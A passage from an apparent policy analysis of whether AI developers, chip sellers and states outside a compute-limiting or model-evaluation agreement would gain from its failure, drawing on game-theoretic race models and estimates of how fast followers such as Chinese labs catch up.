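Such a follower also has trouble winning the customers that a slowdown would free. Graham and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, note that Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups when it launched Kimi K3 in July because it had too little computing power to serve everyone. Lower prices limit the gain further. Chinese models cost between $0.04 and $0.50 per task and Claude models between $2 and $4, according to Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). If a tenth of Anthropic's business moved to Chinese models, Anthropic would lose $6.5 billion a year, but the new suppliers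 would earn at most about $1.6 billion for the same number of tasks.

Joining might be no easier for DeepSeek. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, a developer would move most of its research chips to serving customers. DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its computing power for training, according to 张. It receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models, since anyone may host them. If it joined, it would give up most of its research and have few paying customers to serve with the spare chips.

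A dependent follower is therefore likely to benefit from a compute agreement for some months and then want it to end. If the agreement closes the rental market on the first day, the follower may oppose it from the start. But if the US government were about to ban the rentals anyway, the follower would gain nothing by bringing down the agreement, and it might even join if members could rent chips legally.

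Under an evaluation agreement, members keep releasing better models, and the follower can keep learning from them a few weeks late. It is a free rider unless the assessors also require members to guard against distillation. The follower's foreign sales matter more under this kind of agreement. MiniMax earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside China and Zhipu only 9.8%, according to Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. A rule that shut untested models out of foreign markets would have hurt MiniMax badly and made it likely to join, while Zhipu could have ignored the rule. Zhipu's position has probably changed since, because its revenue has grown so much and Amazon began to offer one of its models in October 2026.

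### Companies that give their models away

Some developers publish their models for free and make money from another business. Alibaba's AI cloud and computing services earned $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about twelve times what Alibaba earns per quarter, at the current rate, from access to its models. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* explains that free models attract developers, who then pay Alibaba for the computing power to run them. Alibaba's cloud also offers models from Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek, so it earns money even when a customer prefers a competitor's model.

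ByteDance earns much of its return from advertising. Its video model made short dramas much cheaper to produce, and about 128,000 of them came out in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 33,000 in all of 2025. Their producers then bought advertisements on ByteDance's apps to find viewers.

A company without a second business has a harder time profiting from a model after publishing its weights. Zhipu published the weights of its GLM-5.3-Flash model in August 2026 and sold access to it at half price. Within three weeks, 26 other companies offered the same model on OpenRouter, eight of them for less, and Zhipu's share of the model's use fell from 88% to 22%.

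An outsider like Alibaba is a free rider under a compute agreement. If the members' models stop improving, free models like Alibaba's stay competitive for longer, and each new user is a possible cloud customer. Alibaba becomes hostile to the agreement only if it cuts off the chips Alibaba's cloud needs. The company's other income also protects it less than it once did. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, down from 170 billion a year earlier.

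An evaluation agreement is more awkward for developers that give their models away, because others can modify a published model after it passes its tests. If members' cloud services could host only tested versions, these developers would lose much of the audience that brings them customers. If the agreement covered only models sold by their own developers, it would have very little effect on them.

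Whether a developer gains from a failed agreement may also change when it starts to charge for its model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a company that sells access to the model and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate contract. Moonshot is seeking up to 30% of the related revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to 张. Graham and Xu point out that this income exposes Moonshot to American regulation in a way that free downloads did not. The American cloud companies could also make an approved safety test a condition of the contract, which would give Moonshot a commercial reason to take the test.

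### New entrants and the charge of raising rivals' costs

A new entrant usually gains from a compute agreement, because the leaders have agreed to slow down and its own training runs are below the threshold. It remains a free rider until its runs reach the threshold, or until the members lower the threshold to account for better algorithms. It then faces the same limit as the leaders without having had their years of unrestricted growth, so it may want the agreement to fail.

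Testing requirements can hurt a small developer much earlier. MiniMax had revenue of $79 million in 2025 and an adjusted net loss of $250 million, according to Fortune (2026). A hypothetical $5 million testing bill would have taken 6% of that revenue, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's current revenue. There seems to be no public figure for what testing costs a small developer, so it is unclear whether $5 million is realistic.

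Critics of safety rules suspect that the established companies want this effect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites two of them, Doctorow and Horowitz, who warned in 2026 that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Steven Salop and David Scheffman made the general argument in *Raising Rivals' Costs* in 1983 that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises its competitors' costs by enough more, even if those competitors stay in business.

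A variant of the five-firm market shows when this is profitable. Suppose four established firms produce at no cost, a fifth is less efficient, and all five must pay the same fixed fee for testing. A fee just high enough to keep the fifth firm out lets the others charge more, but they have to pay it too. They gain only if the fifth firm would have sold less than about 42% as much as each of them, so keeping out an equally efficient rival would lower their profit. When they do gain, their profit rises by 4% at most.

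The advantage can be larger if the rule adds to the cost of every sale. In the same kind of market with two equally efficient firms, one gains whenever the rule adds more than twice as much to its rival's cost per sale as to its own. A duty to check every customer could have this effect if only one company has already automated the checks.

So the charge is plausible where small developers bear the same duties as large ones, but much weaker for an agreement that, like Trump's executive order, leaves out most small models. Fees that rise with revenue, or free testing by a public agency, would remove most of the remaining advantage. If an incumbent opposed both, the critics' argument would be stronger.

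The entrants' own views are hard to determine. The Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that in October 2026, start-up founders and investors in San Francisco welcomed the government's hands-off approach. Attendees at the event it describes expected higher profits for companies that build AI-powered defence and security systems. Most such companies do not train frontier models, so a frontier testing rule might affect them only through the price and release date of the models they buy.

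### State-backed developers

A developer with state support may care less about profit and more about catching up. That makes it a free rider under a compute agreement, since its government benefits when leading foreign developers slow down, even if the developer wins no customers. Penalties may also have less effect on it. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off to protect its own chip industry. A government that turns down chips to protect its own industry is unlikely to sign an agreement quickly to get them.

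A developer's government may want dangerous models tested but refuse to let foreign assessors examine them because it does not trust them. The developer will then probably stay out of the agreement until its government joins, perhaps with domestic testers whose results the other members accept. Until then, it saves the cost of testing but loses some foreign customers. If the members try to force the developer to join, its government can retaliate in ways that a private company cannot.

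It is less clear how many Chinese developers fit this description. State funds and related institutions supplied about 25% of direct investment in China's AI industry in 2026, according to 凤凰网. In chips and servers, state investors supplied 47% and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14%. TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować* (2026) reported that Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks the government is unlikely to fund frontier developers directly. But Caixin Global (2026) found that new money in China's private markets came mainly from state-backed investors, and that the national chip fund had been invited to invest in DeepSeek. The state owns much more of the hardware than of the model companies, though its share in those companies may be growing.

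ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* compares this funding with the state capital that built up China's solar panel and electric car industries. If the government is prepared to support AI developers through long losses in the same way, excluding them from foreign markets will do little to persuade them to join. But a developer can become more commercial quickly. Zhipu earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue from systems installed on customers' own premises, often for government bodies, state companies and banks, but only 13.5% in the first half of 2026. As it turns to cloud services, it has more to lose from rules in foreign markets and so more reason to consider joining.

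### Sellers of chips and cloud capacity

Chip makers and cloud companies have more income at stake in a compute agreement than model developers do. Rhodium estimates American data-centre investment at about $800 billion in 2026, almost eight times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of that pays for chips, and an agreement that capped the total would reduce that spending. A chip seller therefore has the clearest motive of the six to want such an agreement to fail.

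The motive is much weaker if the agreement restricts only what developers do with their chips. Members of Dean and Larsen's scheme would keep all their chips but might order fewer in later years, since they buy chips partly to speed up research.

A clause that bars outsiders from buying chips also costs the seller less than it seems, at least while chips are scarce. Amazon says it will not have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next. 80,000 Hours observes that if a chip does not go to China, someone else will buy it. Once supply catches up with demand, excluding a buyer will mean losing a sale, and a seller who plans ahead may oppose the clause long before then.

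An evaluation agreement hardly affects chip sales, and testing itself needs some computing power. Nvidia's signature on the White House Accord is consistent with this, because the accord puts no limit on chips. The signature is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a cap.

Cloud companies have mixed interests. They profit from hosting outsiders' models, so they would lose some business if untested models were banned. That market is still small but growing. Among American businesses in a spending index that paid for AI, 6.1% paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune (2026). A cloud company that already tests its own models could gain from a ban if it could sell customers a tested copy of a free model.

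### Other reasons to stay out

A developer may stay out of an agreement, or oppose it, for reasons unrelated to its finances. It may think the danger is small. It may fear that joining a promise to slow down would expose it to litigation like the subscribers' antitrust lawsuit. Or it may believe that the incumbents wrote the rules for their own benefit. The Los Angeles Times reports that some critics saw the September calls for a slowdown as a way to please investors before the companies' stock market listings.

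Offering to remove one objection at a time can help distinguish some of these motives. A developer worried about antitrust law should be willing to sign once the government protects the agreement from antitrust lawsuits, and one that objects to the cost of testing should accept free testing. A developer that doubts the danger has no reason to change its mind after either offer, but it might sign anyway to please a customer or a regulator. A company that wants the agreement to fail can keep finding new objections, so its answer to a single offer proves little, but a series of refusals on different grounds is stronger evidence of that motive.

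A developer's other actions are also evidence of why it did not sign an agreement. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, so a general dislike of outside testing cannot explain why it did not sign the White House Accord.

It is hardest to tell from people's conduct whether they are acting on sincere belief or commercial interest when both favor the same policy. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has warned that China is "nanoseconds behind" the United States and argues that selling it more Nvidia chips would keep its developers on American technology. David Sacks said that "every month counts" in the race and, as Trump's AI adviser, pushed for looser limits on Nvidia's sales abroad. The New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he was in that role, though Sacks says ethics officials approved his position. 80,000 Hours, which argues for tighter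 export controls, considers these incentives worth noticing. But someone with no shares could also believe that China is less of a threat while it depends on American chips. Telling belief from interest would require a case where they conflict, such as Nvidia supporting a safety rule that reduces its sales.

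## How competition for the lead changes the incentive

In the five-firm example, the outsider gained by selling more while the members sold less. AI developers also compete to be first, because whoever leads when AI becomes far more powerful may win a large and lasting prize. If some developers slow down, an outsider gains customers and a better chance at that prize. But the race may also end in a disaster that ruins every developer, including the winner.

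Researchers have built several models of a race for the lead. None includes an agreement that some developers haven't signed, so any conclusion about non-signatories is an inference from these models.

### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n developers competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so the developer with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

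A developer that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. A developer that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the losing developer as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows anyone's capability, so every developer chooses the same safety level s and wins with probability 1/n. A developer that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. The cut also raises the chance that it wins and causes a disaster by ε/n. Developers therefore choose s = μ/(en), where the gain and the loss balance, or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

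With two developers and both e and μ equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. A third developer raises it to 67%. If enmity between the original two falls by half, they choose complete safety.

The race becomes more dangerous when developers know more about their own and each other's capabilities. If capability matters twice as much as safety (μ = 2), two developers that know neither capability take no risks. The formulas give a 33% chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety.

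In this model, a developer outside a safety agreement would be a free rider. Suppose two of three developers bind themselves to complete safety, with e and μ equal to 1 and all capabilities unknown. The third would do best with a safety level of about 0.69 and would win 63% of the time. Its expected payoff would be 0.44, compared with 0.33 if it joined and 0.11 if the agreement failed. Even without the third developer, the agreement would reduce the chance of disaster from 67% to 19%.

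Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a developer would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Such a developer could have a reason to want the agreement to fail, because the members' extra safety would make a rival's victory less likely to end in disaster.

### The hurdle for one more month of delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the speed of the race from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each developer decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A slower developer has more time to learn about safety before its models become very dangerous. A catastrophe caused by any one developer wipes out the value of all developers.

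The model shows how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a developer will accept it. Five quantities matter:

- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by arriving a month later. Gan uses 0.25%.
- κ measures how much a head start matters. Each extra month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by exp(κ). At Gan's value of 0.075, a year's lead multiplies the odds by 2.5.
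- π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. It equals Π/(Π + NB), where Π is the prize and B is the value that each developer has even if it loses the prize. Gan sets Π at three times B, so π is 0.5 when there are three developers.
- V is the value of a month, the amount by which a month's delay reduces the total hazard. A value of 1% lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

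Suppose one developer considers delaying by a month. Each developer's research contributes one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the delay reduces the hazard by V/N. All N developers benefit, but the developer that delays counts only its own benefit.

With the delay, the developer loses r because its payoff arrives later, and it also becomes less likely to win the prize. When all developers are level, a month's delay lowers its chance of winning by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this by the prize, Π, and dividing by the developer's expected value, Π/N + B, gives a loss of κ(N − 1)π/N.

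The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

**V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

The threshold is much lower for a rule that binds every developer. If they all take a month longer, the hazard falls by the full V and each developer's chance of winning the prize stays the same. The delay is worthwhile for them as a group whenever V is at least r, or 0.25%.

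| Developers | From discounting, Nr | From the prize, κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% |

In Gan's main example, V rises as developers speed up, so a higher hurdle means a faster race. Three racing developers finish in 18 months. Under the best common rule, they spend 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, take 69 months, and face a 6% chance of catastrophe.

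### More developers, more speed

The table assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many developers share it. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each new developer brings its own hazard. The pressure from the prize then peaks at three developers, and each developer may slow down as more arrive. The total danger still rises with each added developer in his calculations, which go up to five.

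Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, developers divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same pool of resources is split among more developers, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

They also find that above a critical number of developers, every developer keeps racing even though it expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains, in an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a developer even if it had left the race, so it may as well try to win.

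A developer in that position would gain a lot from an agreement that restrained everyone. If it stays out, that is probably because its own signature would not stop the others, and it might sign once enough of them had signed. An ordinary free rider, by contrast, becomes less willing to join as more of the others restrain themselves.

The paper also complicates the case for denying chips to outsiders. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. But UChicago Harris reports that when there are few developers, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because developers spend some of them on safety. Denying chips to a lone outsider could therefore slow its progress but make the AGI it builds more dangerous.

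### What restraint achieves when others keep racing

An agreement that leaves out capable developers achieves much less than one that binds them all. Gan calculates what happens if one of three developers cuts its research and the other two respond as they like. The last column below shows the resulting reduction in risk as a share of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three.

| Research share of the restrained developer | Research share of its rivals | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three accept the limit | Share of the full reduction |
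|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down in all three rows, but they could speed up in other cases. When one developer holds back, each of its rivals becomes more likely to win the prize. If the prize is large compared with the rest of a rival's business, that rival now has much more to lose in a catastrophe, so it slows down. If the prize is small, the better odds mainly give the rival more reason to compete, so it speeds up.

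Gan finds that when one developer slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), where Π is the prize and N is the number of developers. The prize must therefore be more than three times B with three developers, eight times with four and fifteen times with five. In his main example, Π/B equals N(N − 2), so slight restraint by one developer has no effect on the others. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, a credible commitment to caution leads competitors to slow down too.

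Members of an agreement therefore cannot assume that an outsider will follow their example. Their restraint is more likely to spread in a small industry with a large prize. In a crowded industry, it may lead the outsider to speed up, even if the outsider does not want to damage the agreement.

In Gan's model, the White House Accord does not slow the race, because it audits safety but lets each developer choose its speed, so the hurdle stays at 8.3%. Audits could still reduce the danger if they led developers to use a larger share of their computing power for safety. If every developer raised that share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But developers would also raise the share they use for research from 50% to 75%, because racing would be less dangerous. With the same 25% share for safety and a common limit on research, the chance of catastrophe would be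 about 4%.

The Accord does not require its signatories to slow down, so an outsider gains no lead from it and would lose none if it collapsed. The outsider benefits only to the extent that the audits reduce the shared danger, which gives it little reason to defend or attack the Accord.

### An outsider to a speed limit

An agreement that limits speed gives an outsider much more to gain. Suppose two of Gan's three developers cut their research to 5% while the third stays out and remains at 50%. Under his formulas, the outsider finishes about 15 months before the other two, and its chance of winning the prize rises from 33% to 61%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 55%.

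The table gives the outsider's expected payoff in multiples of B. The first column uses Gan's level of danger. The second is for an outsider that thinks there is no danger.

| Outcome | Outsider that accepts the danger | Outsider that dismisses it |
|---|---|---|
| It stays out and the agreement survives | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| It joins | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| The agreement fails | 0.5 | 1.9 |

Both outsiders are free riders, but they respond differently to penalties. The one that accepts the danger joins if the penalty for staying out is about 0.1, and it is still much better off than it would be without the agreement. The one that dismisses the danger joins only when the penalty reaches about 0.9. At that level it would rather see the agreement fail than either stay out or join, like the fifth firm when compliance was expensive.

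The gap between 1.8 and 1.9 is small. Gan leaves out the income that a member could earn by moving chips from research to serving customers, which might close the gap. An outsider that saw no danger would also race faster than 50%. This would raise its payoff if it stayed outside the agreement or if there were no agreement, but not if it joined.

A stricter agreement makes staying out more attractive. If the two members cut their research to 0.06%, an outsider that accepts the danger gets 2.2 by staying at 50% and 1.6 by joining. The penalty needed to make it join rises from about 0.1 to about 0.7. Nordhaus found the same pattern in his climate club, where higher carbon prices required higher tariffs.

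### When two rivals can slow down together

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one speed for the whole race, so it cannot punish a rival that speeds up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two developers change speed at any time, so each can respond to the other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, and a racing developer advances at a faster speed, 1. Danger arises only while the more capable developer is ahead of safety research.

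A developer's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. If both slow from 1 to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's slowdown makes up for part of the loss. If only one slows down, it gives up (1 − g)α. The outcome depends on how the danger of racing, expressed as a rate, compares with these two amounts:

- **Low danger, below (1 − g)(α − β).** Racing pays more than joint restraint, so the developers cannot sustain permanent pacing.
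- **Middling danger, between the two amounts.** Both racing and pacing can last. Each developer does best to pace if its rival will do the same, and to race if its rival will race regardless.
- **High danger, above (1 − g)α.** Pacing can last, but permanent racing cannot, because a developer gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In the middle range, the outcome can depend heavily on what a developer expects its rival to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the paper sets the danger at 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. A developer with a small lead slows down if it expects its rival to catch up and then slow down too. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races as well, because it earns 0.345 by racing from the start and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up. This difference of under 2% determines whether both developers end up safe or in a permanent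 race.

Even in the pacing equilibrium, the developer that is behind races until it catches up, because its progress adds profit but no danger, and because going slowly would make the leader less willing to wait. Members of an agreement therefore cannot conclude that an outsider wants the agreement to fail because it is catching up at full speed, and its behavior after it catches up is better evidence of its intentions.

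In the low range, an outsider would keep racing. In the middle range, it would stop if it expected the members to keep to their agreement, so visible doubts about the agreement could turn a future partner into a competitor. The outsider also can't be sure that the members will wait for it, because the leader in the model does better to keep racing, despite the danger, if safety research is too far behind.

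Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research advances quickly and developers care more about later profits. A company that must impress investors before its next funding round may care mostly about the near future, so it could keep racing at a level of danger that would persuade a richer competitor to slow down.

### Hidden capabilities

Developers usually have more capable AI systems internally than the ones they sell. In a second version of the model, developers see a rival's progress only when it releases a system, after a fixed delay. A developer can then race in secret and gain a permanent lead before its rival responds.

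In the middle range, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. With α, β and g as before, a discount rate of 3 and a constant danger of 0.9 whenever the leader is ahead of safety research, the paper's formula gives each developer 0.400 for pacing. A developer that breaks away gets 0.345 if its rival notices at once, but 0.410 if the rival takes one unit of time to notice. The longest delay that still supports pacing is about 0.6 units. When the danger is low enough, pacing fails even with a very short delay, but when it is high enough, pacing can survive any delay.

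An outsider is probably harder to observe than a member because it has not accepted the agreement's audits. The members may give up their restraint for fear of what it could be building, even if it is well behind and hopes their restraint will continue. An outsider that benefits from the agreement therefore has a reason to be open about its progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that evaluators working inside a company could shorten the delay. An outsider could admit such evaluators without signing anything, and it would give up some secrecy but would not have to slow down.

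This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, developers choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to what they learn about each other, whereas here each developer holds back because its rival would notice and retaliate. Developers that release several models a year are closer to the second case. Armstrong and colleagues' finding may still apply near the end of a race, when a developer learns that a competitor is just behind and there is no time left to respond.

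### The prize, the danger and the shared loss

The numbers in these models are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as a scenario. He then chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The prize is the largest part of the hurdle partly because he set it to account for whatever speed the other terms could not.

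The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If the prize is 25% of total value instead of 50% and nothing else changes, the three developers spend 8% of their computing power on research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. An outsider that expects customers to switch easily to the next good model has less reason to race for a lead than one that expects the first winner to keep its customers.

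A developer's estimate of the danger matters as much. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a month's delay at that speed reduces the hazard by only 1.7%, compared with 8.3% in the main example. Below about 12%, discounting would push developers past Gan's assumed speed even without a prize. The surveys of AI researchers that he cites give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although their questions were not specifically about a race at full speed. A developer with an estimate that low would have little reason to slow down on its own.

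Governments that take the danger seriously may see the race differently from companies. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring decisive military power should also expect the race to risk war and loss of control. Each state would then prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the others to. Such a state would stay outside an agreement because it could not check what the members were doing, so better verification would be more likely than penalties to bring it in. The argument fails for a government that wants the military advantage and doubts that it would lose control.

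All these models also assume that a catastrophe hurts every developer, whoever causes it. This gives an outsider a reason to want the members to be careful, but not always a reason to be careful itself. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer decides when to deploy by comparing the payoff from going first with the payoff from following. The loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it does not affect the decision.

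Suppose deployment costs 1 and is safe 80% of the time, the leader gets 80% of the AI's value and the follower 20%, and a catastrophe costs each of them 10. Under the formulas as Kapelko restates them, going first beats following once the AI is worth more than 2.1, but deploying it is profitable on average only above 4.7. Between those values, both developers race to deploy even though they should expect a loss. If a catastrophe costs 100 instead of 10, deployment is profitable on average only when the AI is worth more than 33, but going first still beats following above 2.1.

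The danger does not deter developers there because holding back cannot prevent the catastrophe. In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, holding back can make the world safer, so a greater danger can lead to more restraint. The same applies to an outsider close to the lead, since its own speed affects the risk. But if an outsider believes the members will deploy a dangerous system whatever it does, warnings about the size of the catastrophe are unlikely to change its behaviour. Kapelko lists two measures that might: making the developer that causes a disaster bear more of the cost, and sharing the winner's gains with those who come second.

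## How fast outsiders catch up when signatories slow down

Developers that slow down together can lose their lead to an outsider that keeps going. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies in democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Developers in China, which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) governs, would be outside the agreement among democracies. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, he warned, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

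Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. The size of the lead alone would not determine whether the country could slow down, because a follower six months behind may need much more or somewhat less than six months to catch up.

### Catch-up time after a halt

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leaders and keeps pace with them. If the leaders stopped and the follower kept its present speed, it would catch up in six months. But the follower has less to learn from the leaders as the gap closes, so it slows down as it catches up.

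Gan turns this into a formula in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The follower's own research moves it forward by a fixed amount, a, each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap. If the gap is G, the follower's speed is a + δG. Once the leaders halt, this speed decays at the rate δ. The follower draws level when diffusion has run out and its speed is down to a. If u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the time of the halt, the speed has to fall by a factor of 1 + u, which takes

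**T\* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u)**

months. T\* is the catch-up time, and u equals δG₀/a, where G₀ is the gap when the leaders stop.

If capability is measured in months of the leaders' normal progress, a six-month lead is a gap of 6 and the follower's speed is 1. If u is 3.9, the follower's own research supplies about 0.2 of that speed and diffusion supplies the other 0.8. Diffusion therefore closes about 13% of the gap each month, and the follower catches up in ln(4.9)/0.133, or about 12 months.

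| Months after the halt | Gap left, in months of progress | Follower's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months, so a customer choosing between the two would notice the leaders' halt long before the follower overtook them.

Gan calculated u, the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion, rather than measuring it. He used the AI Futures Project's figures of 12 months for the catch-up time and four to eight months for the lead. Diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. The formula shows how these quantities are related, but the 12-month figure is a forecaster's judgement.

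A follower that does its own research catches up much faster. In a scenario Gan considers, a follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader and no diffusion, needs only 4.4 months to catch up because it now has more chips than the leader had when doing the same research. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic halted without Meta or xAI, a competitor with comparable chips could catch up in less time than its lag.

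### When the leaders slow without stopping

Most proposals would slow the leaders without stopping them. If the leaders advance at speed ν, the gap moves towards (ν − a)/δ. The follower never overtakes as long as the leaders move at least as fast as the follower's own research, because this limit is then zero or more.

In the example, the leaders stay ahead indefinitely if they keep working at a fifth of their normal speed or more. At half speed, their lead shrinks towards 2.2 months of progress. If they then had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in 6.8 months instead of 12. If the leaders slow to a tenth of their normal speed, the follower overtakes them after about 16 months. Amodei's warning therefore applies to a halt or a very large slowdown. The leaders could keep up a moderate slowdown for years without losing their lead, but they would lose much of the time they have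 to react to a surprise.

In Gan's fuller model, where progress accelerates on both sides, the leaders keep their lead permanently if they devote at least 0.86% of their computing power to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. This threshold is low because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leaders' speed when both have equally capable models. Gan also assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the leaders can match the follower's speed with less than 2% of the computing power they usually devote to research.

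The strictest limits would still fall below this floor. In Gan's model of competing developers, the best common rule had each developer spend 0.06% on capability research. They would lose the lead after about 13.6 months under that rule if a foreign follower were racing. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving their successors) by a year. Under Gan's square-root rule, a cut from 50% to 15% leaves research at 55% of full speed, well above what the leaders need to stay ahead.

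The timing of a slowdown also affects how much danger the outsider adds. In Gan's scenario, a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A rule that caps the leader's monthly risk raises this to 97%, because it slows the leader mainly near the end, when models are most capable, and lets a less careful follower catch up. A steady limit of 5% on capability research, with 25% of computing power going to safety, lowers the chance to 41%.

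Those figures are based on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps through a defensive intervention. If both programmes finish, the steady limit still leaves an 86% chance of catastrophe. In that case, an outsider that spends little on safety can cancel most of what the members' restraint achieves, even if it wants the agreement to last.

### Why growing compute shortens the time to respond

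Developers can keep buying chips during a pause in research. Gan assumes that each side's computing power doubles every six months, which doubles its research capacity every year. A follower that starts catching up at the beginning of a pause needs 12 months. If both sides pause and the follower starts catching up a year later, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs only 5.74. The gap in capability is the same each time, but the follower has far more chips to close it with.

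These shorter times apply to two states that have both agreed to pause, one of which secretly resumes. In Gan's example, each state gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks away and the other does not respond. Inspectors discover a secret programme at a rate of m per month, and inspection costs each state 27 times m. If they discover it before the follower catches up, the other state restarts and both race again.

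Inspections deter cheating only if m multiplied by the catch-up time is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. But neither state will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Together, these conditions require a catch-up time of at least 6.9 months. Growing compute shortens the catch-up time below this minimum after 18.9 months, and adequate inspections then cost more than cooperation is worth. If inspections cost half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. Both dates are illustrative because they depend on payoffs that Gan chose as examples.

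The 18.9 months does not apply to an outsider, because it has accepted neither the pause nor the inspectors. It starts catching up on the first day, and Gan's initial figure of 12 months already allows for its growing stock of chips. The shorter times matter when a member leaves after a year or two, or when an outsider builds data centres during the pause but does not yet use them for research. In that second case, the outsider's models would not improve, but the members would have less and less time to respond.

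Members can restart development when an outsider comes too close, without having to prove that it broke a promise. Gan's states lack this advantage against each other. But preparing to restart uses up some of the time members have before the outsider catches up. An outsider that profits from the pause has a reason to stay far enough behind that members don't restart, or to conceal how close it is.

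### How far behind Chinese developers are

Researchers usually measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones by finding how long ago American models reached the scores Chinese models get now. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. This is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months.

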